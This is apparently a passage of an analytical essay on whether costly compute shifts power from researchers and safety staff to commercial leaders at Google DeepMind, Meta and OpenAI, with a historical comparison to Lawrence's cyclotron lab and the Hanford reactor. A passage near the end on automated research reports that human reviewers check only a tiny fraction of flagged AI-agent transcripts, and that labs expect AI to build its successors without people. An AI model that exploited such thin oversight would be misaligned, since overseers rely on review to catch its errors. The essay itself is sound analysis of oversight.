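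They also became less free to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One person told the newspaper that the lab had blocked a paper because it made Google's Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. Someone close to the lab denied that it suppressed papers about security flaws.

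Google had an obvious commercial reason for the delays. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and published it in 2017 for anyone to use. Delaying that kind of paper leaves all researchers with less freedom, but it has little to do with safety. Blocking an unflattering safety comparison is more serious for safety staff, because publishing unwelcome results is one of the few ways they can put pressure on their employer. But there is only one reported example, from an anonymous source.

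### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again. Its strongest planned model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates. On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff of a leadership change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chairman of the lab and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations without the title of chief executive. He reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet.

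In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One said Google's usual solution when something goes badly is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Another called the change a small step in a longer trend. Google disputed that power was moving and said the lab would keep separate leadership and the freedom to direct its own research.

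Kavukcuoglu's case neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts the hypothesis. He founded DeepMind's deep learning team, so one researcher replaced another. But his standing now depends on delivering Gemini, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times reported that Google's enormous capital budget put pressure on him to show results quickly. This is close to the pressure an investor would put on OpenAI, except that Kavukcuoglu can't look for a different investor.

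Brin, who shares voting control of Alphabet, is also deeply involved in Gemini. He said in June that he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team about whether they were doing what they had planned. A large shareholder with no job at the company would have much less influence over its daily work.

Safety staff may have lost an ally in the change, since Hassabis had published an AI safety framework only weeks earlier. But Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at the lab, told Axios (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026) that Hassabis wasn't consistently present there, so he may not have been much help in ordinary disputes.

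### The transfer of the responsibility team

Three weeks later, news broke that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind. The team would join global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy, in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

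Members of the responsibility team told managers that the move would make them less independent and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the same fears about access and the team's ability to detect threats. Google's reason was that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

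The AI responsibility team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and the safety teams that work on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in the lab, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. The article is an anonymous summary and a weak source. If it is right, Google moved some safety staff out of DeepMind and kept others in the same lab as the people who train the models.

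Moving testers into global affairs creates a conflict of interest, because people there have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and a test showing that Gemini could help a terrorist would make that harder. Taking testers out of the lab whose models they test could still make them more independent. Investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to sit outside the Shuttle programme for this reason after the loss of Columbia. An independent audit department that reported to Alphabet's board would keep testers out of the lab and avoid the conflict.

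The fear about access is that a team will learn late about a new model and have less time to test it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that team loses real authority even if its formal duties stay the same.

Google once argued for keeping such teams in the lab. In April 2024 it moved the responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. At the same time, it said it was moving other responsibility teams into its central trust and safety group. Either placement can be reasonable, depending on the team, but Google hasn't publicly explained why closeness to the models mattered less in 2026.

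Google also set a discouraging precedent with its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects for ethical problems. It moved the team into global affairs in 2022, and staff had similar worries then. OODA Loop's brief, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, describes the team as Google's main internal ethics watchdog. In January 2024 the team's founder left the post, and Google split up the team of about 30. The longer report behind the brief, also titled *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, found that 90% of them went to trust and safety, another part of global affairs, and that Google apparently laid off nobody. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form.

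The transfer looks more like part of a general centralisation that began because Gemini was late. The evidence doesn't show that the responsibility team had lost an argument over a launch. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Gemini's delays on Google's neglect of coding, and the article doesn't mention safety testing as a cause. Google wasn't short of money either. The transfer still put the testers in a worse position to object, and it is hard to say the move was for their benefit when their requests to stay were refused.

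In July OpenAI had done the opposite and moved its safety teams under research. Each company said its change would make safety work more effective, so the direction of a move is poor evidence by itself of how much power safety staff have. Better evidence would be how early each team sees a new model a year later, and whether it has delayed one.

### The same Pentagon demand at Google and Anthropic

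In February 2026 Anthropic rejected terms that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. In April Google accepted such terms for Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, because they feared the military would use Gemini for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Turner resigned over the deal in June, after more than two years on DeepMind's safety team. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes his months of trying to stop it. He raised it with Dean and messaged the chief executive. He says senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that nobody evaluated the framework he had proposed. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

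This is the clearest case at Google of a safety researcher losing a specific dispute, and lack of money can't explain it. Google could have done without the contract more easily than Anthropic could withstand the Pentagon's punishment. OpenAI, which relies on outside investors, signed a similar deal, so a lab's funding source doesn't predict which side it took.

A rich parent may even have made it harder to refuse the Pentagon's demand. By April Google had seen the government label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. A similar label could have hurt Google's cloud business as well as its AI lab, and Google has many other interests in Washington. Google's leaders had also removed, in February 2025, before the demand, a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

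### Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team

Meta's Responsible AI team, created in 2019, worked on problems such as biased training data. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team. Most members moved to the group that built generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

The team already had little authority before November. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had left little of the team, and that its projects needed long negotiations with other departments before they could go ahead. Moving its members to the product group could have given them more influence over what Meta released, provided they still had time for safety work and someone listened to them.

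Meta made a profit of $39 billion in 2023, so it could afford the team, but it cut jobs throughout the company that year. Ordinary cost-cutting probably explains the layoffs. The final break-up came as Meta was moving people into generative AI to catch up with OpenAI. No dispute over a dangerous model is publicly known, and neither explanation requires one.

### Meta's research lab and the competition for compute

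Meta's long-term research lab, FAIR, also lost influence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, founded it in 2013 and gave its researchers a lot of freedom. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a language model that FAIR researchers had built, and created a separate product group for generative AI.

The Information later reported that several of LLaMA's creators had left after fighting with another Meta team over compute. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR closer to the product group and said that Meta would have about 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year. Even so, former employees told Fortune in April 2025 that FAIR was "dying a slow death" while the product group had priority. LeCun disagreed and called it a new beginning for the lab.

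As at OpenAI, having more chips didn't end the competition for them. Meta's capital spending rose from $28 billion in 2023 to $72 billion in 2025, but its researchers still had to compete with product teams. Expensive compute can therefore affect internal power even when no one is raising money. When a single experiment uses thousands of chips, a manager has to choose between experiments, and a project that could improve next quarter's product is easier to defend.

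That disadvantage applies to anyone whose work takes a long time to become useful. It affects a safety researcher studying models that don't exist yet, but it also affected LeCun, who publicly dismissed fears that AI would take over. His defeats are evidence that long-term researchers lost power at Meta, but they are little evidence about the power of safety staff.

### The reorganisation of 2025

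In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. Zuckerberg responded in June by paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. He put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also made very large pay offers to researchers at rival labs. Joelle Pineau, who had run FAIR, had left in May.

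In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new division. The cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab, the small group of mostly new recruits training the next models. Meta also cut staff who reviewed its products for privacy and legal risks, and said automated checks could do more of that work. In November LeCun announced he was leaving to start his own company. He later told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole generative AI group.

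His account is one-sided, but the order of events supports it. The product group that had beaten FAIR in competing for compute lost its position within months of a bad launch. If commercial leaders had simply been gaining power over researchers, that group should have kept its position. The people who gained power in 2025 were those Zuckerberg thought could build a better model, and many of them were researchers.

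### A parent's budget compared with outside investors

Resource dependence theory suggests that a parent company has more power over a lab than investors do. Anthropic can buy compute from several companies and use the competition between them to negotiate. Google DeepMind has one owner, which funds it, supplies its chips and appoints its head. In a budget dispute with Pichai, Hassabis couldn't threaten to move Gemini to Amazon.

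Parent companies also care what investors think, even when those investors can't outvote management. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost more than half their value in a year, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging Zuckerberg to cut staff and spending. Two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 layoffs. The letter may have made little difference, since Zuckerberg had other reasons to cut, including falling revenue. By 2025 Meta was also using outside money directly for AI. In October of that year it sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged a $27 billion financing deal for a data centre in Louisiana. The distinction between labs that raise money and labs that don't is therefore less clear than it was in 2021.

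Product competition seems to have been the main cause of the changes at Google since 2023. The company reorganised when ChatGPT threatened search and again when Gemini fell behind, and it had plenty of money both times. The capital budget probably added urgency in 2026. But in DeepMind's failed bid for independence, the founders' need for a rich owner mattered more than competition from any rival.

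Competition and Zuckerberg's judgement explain Meta's choices better than its budget does. He could have kept funding FAIR generously with little risk to the company, and shareholders could not have removed him for it. He chose to bet on new people after Llama 4 failed. A different chief executive with the same budget might have kept LeCun.

Competition also depends on outside capital, though. ChatGPT, which alarmed Google in 2022, came from OpenAI, which had taken $1 billion from Microsoft to pay for compute. Google and Meta now compete with two companies that have raised far more than that. A safety team at Google can therefore lose influence because investors funded a competitor.

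## How much leverage researchers have against capital

The strongest objection to the hypothesis is that a lab that spends more on compute may come to depend more on its researchers. Chips are worth little without people who know how to use them, and such people are rare. Google, for example, had as much as $205 billion for capital projects in 2026 and still fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist argued in early 2025 that a lab's technical employees may hold more power than its chief executive, because losing staff could be fatal for the lab. An AI technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but the investor still thinks losing staff could be fatal.

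Rising compute costs strengthen the argument. If a researcher finds a way to get 1% more out of a lab's compute, the discovery is worth about $160 million a year at OpenAI's reported 2025 compute bill of about $16 billion. At the $50 billion Brockman expected for 2026, it is worth $500 million.

### Pay, moves and new labs

Fortune (2025) reported in June that Meta had tried to hire OpenAI staff with $100 million signing bonuses. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said none of his best people had accepted. Meta also failed to hire Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind day to day. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Wired later reported Meta pay packages of up to $300 million over four years, but Meta called the report false.

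OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. That comes to about $6 billion, more than a third of what the company reportedly spent on compute that year. Stock compensation was 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

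High pay doesn't always keep people. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Nolan reports that Google had offered some staff large retention bonuses. Employees said colleagues were leaving because rivals offered more, because Google was behind, and because they wanted shares in a lab that was about to go public.

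Google's case is only partial evidence that a lab wastes its compute when researchers leave. Gemini was already late by June, and engineers blamed decisions from the previous summer. Some people left because Google had fallen behind, so its problems partly caused the departures.

Well-known researchers can also raise money for their own labs. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, announced $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which he founded in August with three others. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion with about a dozen employees, according to TechBriefly (2026). Humans&, whose team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, raised $480 million at three months old (SiliconANGLE, *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV*, 2026). David Silver, a leading DeepMind researcher, was reportedly seeking $1 billion for a startup with no product (SiliconANGLE,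 *New AI startup Ineffable Intelligence reportedly raising $1B funding round*, 2026).

| Lab | Amount | Date | Staff | Amount per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans& | $480m | January 2026 | About 20 | $24m |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1bn (sought) | February 2026 | Not reported | n/a |
| AMI Labs | $1.03bn | March 2026 | About 12 | $86m |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2bn | December 2026 | 43 | $28m |

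Investors were paying mainly for the founders, since these labs had little or nothing to sell. But even if Silver raised the full amount, the four sums come to $3.71 billion, which would pay for

3.71 ÷ 50 × 365 ≈ 27 days

of OpenAI's expected compute in 2026. A famous researcher can leave and start a company, but to build a frontier lab they would soon need far more money. Some of it may come from the employer they left. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, and its venture fund invested in Humans&.

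### Whether safety staff share this leverage

The pay figures cover all of OpenAI's employees, so they don't show what a rival would pay for a safety researcher. Indirect evidence suggests that demand is stronger for people who build models. The largest reported offers came from a company trying to catch up in model quality, and investors in the new labs were backing people known for building AI systems. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety have also founded labs, including Anthropic and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, but these founders could also build models.

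Alex Turner, the safety researcher who tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal, planned his campaign around this difference. He judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people who were hard to replace were ready to leave. Then he decided he might need only Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of killer robots.

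At Dean's suggestion, Turner emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none replied. Dean later agreed to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't think Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal. When Dean resigned in August to found Discovery Loop, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him. Dean reportedly left for the fun and freedom of a startup, and nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon.

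Google clearly wanted to keep Dean, which suggests he had leverage. But a safety researcher can rely on a star's leverage only if the star cares enough about the same issue to risk something for it. Such help matters most when executives know the star is willing to leave. If a lab's best model builders would quit over the treatment of its safety team, executives have a reason to treat the team well even if no rival wants to hire its members.

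Less famous staff are easier to replace. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that people who had joined for the lab's original mission could leave, but that "a pipeline" of people early in their careers could fill the jobs. Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch. Many applicants may not have been good enough for frontier research, but a lab replacing an ordinary engineer has plenty of people to consider.

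### Shares, contracts and the fear of dismissal

Even employees whom rivals want to hire may find it expensive to leave. Labs usually grant shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Someone with $6 million of shares vesting evenly over four years gives up $4.5 million by leaving after the first year. If the share price has doubled by then, they give up $9 million.

Anthropic's valuation rose roughly fifteenfold between July 2025 and May 2026. An employee with $1 million of unvested shares at the start could have had around $15 million at stake by the end, minus any shares that had vested and any dilution from new shares. Someone who could lose that much has a strong reason to avoid quarrels, including quarrels about safety.

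Going public can give researchers more leverage, because once employees can sell vested shares on the stock market, some will be rich enough to resign and say what they think. OpenAI still arranges its employees' share sales, so it could exclude critics from them.

New employees used to face an extra risk, because their first shares vested only after a year. An employee due $1.5 million a year in stock who lost their job after 11 months would have left with none of the roughly $1.4 million they had worked for. OpenAI cut the waiting period to six months in April 2025 and ended it in December. The aim was to let new staff "take risks without fear of being let go" before they received any shares, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). OpenAI made these changes to compete for staff, but they also make it less financially risky for a new safety tester to object to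 a launch.

Under the exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024, departing employees risked losing even their vested shares. The agreements barred them from criticizing the company or revealing the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize it.

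In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, let staff report concerns anonymously, support a culture of open criticism, and protect employees who went public after other channels had failed.

California has since written part of this into law. Since January 2026, the state has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of its frontier AI law. The protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and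 send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

Safety staff are therefore better protected in this respect than most of the engineers who build the models. But the law doesn't list journalists or private testing groups among the people staff can report to. It would probably have been of limited help to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 over their contact with an outside safety organisation.

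Google's staff describe a similar fear. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned that month over military contracts and spoke to the BBC although her contract restricted her from doing so. "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life," she said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). She also said people feared retaliation. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori objected on moral grounds and could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. California's protections cover catastrophic risks and breaches of its frontier AI law, so they would do little for someone with her kind of objection,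 even if she worked in California.

### Open letters, resignations and a union

Employees acting together have less reason to fear dismissal, and Google's staff once got their way like this. In 2018 thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Staff have tried similar methods since, with less success:

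| Letter | Signatures | Demand | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff, February 2026 | Over 450 at first, later nearly 1,000 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Both companies signed deals, and OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its own |
| Letter to Pichai, Google staff, April 2026 | About 600, later around 1,000 | Reject all classified military work | Google signed |
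| Letter on pacing AI, staff of several labs, July 2026 | Over 1,000 | US support for an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support |

Nearly 400 of the first 450 signatures on the February letter came from Google employees, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By the time TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the total had reached almost 1,000. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of the rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

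Altman apologised for OpenAI's deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so pressure from staff may not have been the only reason.

More than 20 Google directors and vice presidents signed the April letter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google still told employees that it "proudly" worked with the US military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes legal experts who thought Google's terms were even weaker than OpenAI's, although OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

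Google gave in to its staff over Maven but not in 2026, partly because its rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. She also said companies wanted to redirect money into AI, which they thought might replace engineers. If she is right, the cost of AI has weakened Google's staff even though the company has plenty of money.

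The letters also put less pressure on the companies than OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, when almost all the staff threatened to quit and had jobs available elsewhere. The reported demands in the February and April letters included no threat to quit, and the signatories were a small minority of Google's workforce.

*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff in Britain launched a bid in May 2026 for what would be the first union at a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the union should represent. A recognised union could bargain for people whom Google could easily replace individually, but it would still have to persuade Google to discuss military contracts.

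The July letter had much more powerful supporters, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That makes it weak evidence of staff leverage. The signatories wanted the government to act, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic largely agreed with them. OpenAI paused some training in August, but the July break-in alone may have prompted this.

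### What automated research would change

Some people think that whatever leverage researchers have will soon disappear. Their argument runs like this:

1. AI agents are taking over a growing share of AI research.
2. A lab can get more agents by buying compute, while a good researcher takes years to train.
3. When someone leaves, the lab will therefore be able to replace most of their work with compute.
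4. Threatening to leave will then achieve little, and power will go to those who pay for the compute.

The first premise has strong support. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the labs' own figures. Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

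Investors are also betting on automation. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making automated AI research the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

The third premise is much less certain. People still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. If agents do everything else quickly, those human steps take up most of the remaining time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall speed-up when a share p of the work becomes s times as fast:

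speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Take a project that needs 100 hours, of which 10 are decisions by an expert. If agents do the other 90 hours of work 20 times as fast, the project takes 4.5 + 10 = 14.5 hours, a speed-up of about 6.9. Now suppose the expert leaves and a replacement takes twice as long over the decisions:

| | With the expert | With the replacement | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
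| Before automation | 100 hours | 110 hours | 10% |
| After automation | 14.5 hours | 24.5 hours | 69% |

Automation has made the expert much harder to replace, even though their work hasn't changed. The 90 hours of other work may have employed several people, who have lost most of their leverage. Discovery Loop fits this pattern. Dean says its 43 people have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and are at least ten times as productive per person as anything the company has seen elsewhere. That is a founder's estimate, but investors were still willing to pay $28 million per person in December 2026, when AI was already doing much of the labs' research.

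Safety staff may not be among those who become harder to replace. Pistillo and colleagues find that the people who still make the major decisions include chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policies, and safety committees. Several of these are commercial leaders or answer to them.

Checking the agents' work could give safety staff a similar position, but labs currently ask people to check very little of it. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Those 50 are at most about one in a million of all transcripts, flagged or not. Reviewers may have rare knowledge, but they have little power if the agents can continue without their approval.

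As agents get faster, a lab gains more by removing the remaining human steps. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI will become able to develop its successors without people. Until then, an expert who holds up the whole process has a lot of leverage, but also gives the lab a strong reason to automate their job. A safety reviewer would be harder to remove if the law required a person's approval before a lab trained or released its next model.

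## Large-scale physics: who gained power when experiments became expensive

Physics equipment became enormously expensive decades before AI equipment did. In January 1931 Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, received $500 towards a new machine. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a particle collider whose estimated cost had reached almost $11 billion. Only physicists could say what such machines should measure, so their history helps show whether people with rare expertise stay in charge when the equipment costs far more than their salaries.

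The comparison with AI labs is loose. Governments, charities and a university paid for the physics, so there were no products to launch or customers to lose. The physicists who objected mostly worried about how a weapon would be used or which research got the money, and seldom about whether a machine was safe to run. Hardly any of them had a job like a safety tester's, so their experience is more relevant to the power of researchers in general than to that of safety staff.

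### Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory

Lawrence's machine, the cyclotron, used a magnet to bend charged particles into circles, so that they passed the same electrode repeatedly and gained energy each time. Physicists fired the particles at atomic nuclei to see what happened. Higher energies required bigger magnets, and Lawrence was very good at raising money for them.

His laboratory, now called Berkeley Lab, has published a history of its early years. According to Berkeley Lab's *A New Lab for a New Science*, he obtained an 80-ton magnet yoke in 1931 that a radio company no longer needed, then raised $7,500 from two philanthropic foundations to move and equip it. The university provided the electricity and a disused wooden building. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to give $1.4 million for a single cyclotron, although the planned energy "seemed to defy the laws of nature",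 as Berkeley Lab puts it. That was

$1.4 million ÷ $7,500 ≈ 187 times

as much as he had raised for the first big machine.

The donors influenced what the laboratory did. Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School* describes how Lawrence moved David Sloan, who had just built a successful accelerator, from that work to developing an X-ray tube that two of Lawrence's backers wanted. Later in the 1930s Lawrence raised money by promising medical uses, and one foundation pledged $68,000 for a "medical cyclotron". In May 1937 the staff began a shift from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. to make radioactive phosphorus for experiments by Lawrence's brother John. By July they were working around the clock, mainly to supply biologists.

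Lawrence's laboratory also missed discoveries because he concentrated on building better machines. In April 1932 two physicists in Cambridge, England, split lithium atoms with protons. Berkeley's protons had about eight times as much energy, but the laboratory had no proper detectors. Two years later a French couple, Frédéric Joliot and Irène Joliot-Curie, discovered that bombarding ordinary elements could make them radioactive. Berkeley's cyclotron had been doing this all along without anyone noticing, and Lawrence's group repeated the French result within half an hour of reading about it.

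The fundraising clearly affected which questions took priority, but the laboratory's history also concludes that the laboratory did as well as or better than other accelerator laboratories, because its staff kept their machine running while machines elsewhere broke down. Some of the radioactive materials they made for donors turned out to be important in medicine.

It also strengthened Lawrence's position. When Harvard tried to hire him, the University of California made his laboratory an independent unit within the physics department and promised to help him raise money for the next cyclotron. His staff had much less bargaining power. During the Depression many worked for little or no pay, while the machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

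Resource dependence theory would predict this, but Lawrence had also conceived the cyclotron. Donors were paying for his scientific ideas as well as responding to his salesmanship, so we can't tell from his case how much of his power came from raising money and how much from being a star researcher.

### Alvin Weinberg's warning

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worried about what this kind of success does to scientists. In 1961 he published an essay that popularised the term "Big Science" and asked whether it was ruining science. Expensive projects need public support and so thrive on publicity, which he thought gave them a "journalistic flavor" that conflicted with the scientific method, according to *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011).

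He also feared that large budgets would turn professors into "administrators, housekeepers and publicists". *The Biological Sciences at a Crossroad* (2018), an editorial on his essay, quotes his complaint that the line "between spending money and spending thought is blurring". He worried too that a favoured group of scientists would keep the money from deserving outsiders.

Weinberg ran a large government laboratory, so he was criticising a system that paid for his own work, which makes him more credible. But he relied on judgement from experience rather than measurements, and his forecasts could be badly wrong. He extrapolated the growth in research costs and concluded that science would bankrupt the United States within about twenty years.

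If raising money changes what researchers do all day and which projects they think are worth proposing, as his account suggests, commercial leaders may never have to overrule them in a dispute. On one reading, something similar happened at Anthropic, where the founders kept their votes but came to think like fundraisers.

### How the army and DuPont took over from Chicago

During the Second World War, Weinberg had helped design reactors for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. The reactor work began as a scientists' project. In spring 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, asked the physicist Eugene Wigner to design a water-cooled reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

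The army took over the project that year under General Leslie Groves, who brought in the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium plants. DuPont's first full-scale reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, was designed to produce 250 million watts, more than a million times as much as Chicago's first experimental reactor (Voices of the Manhattan Project, *B Reactor*). DuPont's engineers turned the physicists' ideas into blueprints, and the company and the army built the reactor in 11 months (Gerber 1995). The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, most of it for the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge.

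Wigner disliked the new arrangement. He wanted a "quick and dirty" way of making plutonium and thought DuPont was needlessly slow, Weinberg recalled in an exchange of letters with George Bankoff, an engineer who worked on the reactor. The physicists still had some influence, but much of it came from the government. Bankoff remembered that three academics from Chicago had to persuade an aluminium company to stop making wing parts for bombers and make about 2,000 reactor tubes. The company eventually listened because the academics had a federal order.

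The move from laboratory to factory explains much of this shift. Wigner's group could design a reactor, but it couldn't recruit the workforce or buy the materials to build one on a factory scale. The war also mattered, since the army would probably have wanted control of a new weapon even if it had been cheap.

### The spare tubes at Hanford

Wigner's design for the reactor had 1,500 tubes to hold the uranium. DuPont built it with 2,004, about a third more. Some scientists objected that the company was being too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

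When workers started the reactor in September 1944, it ran for a few hours and then slowly shut down. Later it restarted, then stopped again. The physicist John Wheeler worked out from the timing that two substances were responsible, one turning into the other.

When a uranium nucleus splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons, which split other nuclei. If something else absorbs too many neutrons, the chain reaction dies out. The splitting produces iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in about 6.6 hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well, and as it built up, it stopped the reactor. It then decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, until little enough was left for the reaction to restart.

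The physicists had missed this because they had taken their measurements at almost no power. Once a reactor has run steadily for long enough, the amount of xenon is roughly

xenon = aP ÷ (b + cP),

where P is the reactor's power, a is how fast it produces xenon per unit of power, b is how fast xenon decays, and c is how fast neutrons destroy it per unit of power. When P is close to zero, there is almost no xenon. When P is large, the amount levels off at a ÷ c, because the reactor then destroys xenon about as fast as it makes it.

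Because of that ceiling, enough extra uranium could overcome the xenon. But the operators didn't know in advance how much they would need. They added fuel, and the reactor finally settled at a steady power with about 1,950 tubes loaded, according to Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*. It had used

(1,950 − 1,500) ÷ (2,004 − 1,500) ≈ 89%

of the spare tubes. Bankoff thought that if these had not been enough, the reactor would have been useless, since it sat inside shielding ten feet thick.

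Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, DuPont's head of design, who followed the chemical industry's normal practice of leaving a margin for error. Weinberg heard from Wheeler that George Graves, another DuPont engineer, made the decision, and from someone else that the physicist Enrico Fermi was the first to suggest the larger number. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Roger Rohrbacher repeats a story in which Fermi thought 1,500 tubes were enough. These are recollections, some second-hand, but they mostly agree that DuPont's people pushed the change through.

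Wigner and Weinberg also had a reason for the smaller design. Compton had told them to manage with 200 tons of uranium because it was scarce in 1942. DuPont's extra tubes took about 50 tons more, which had become available by the time the company joined.

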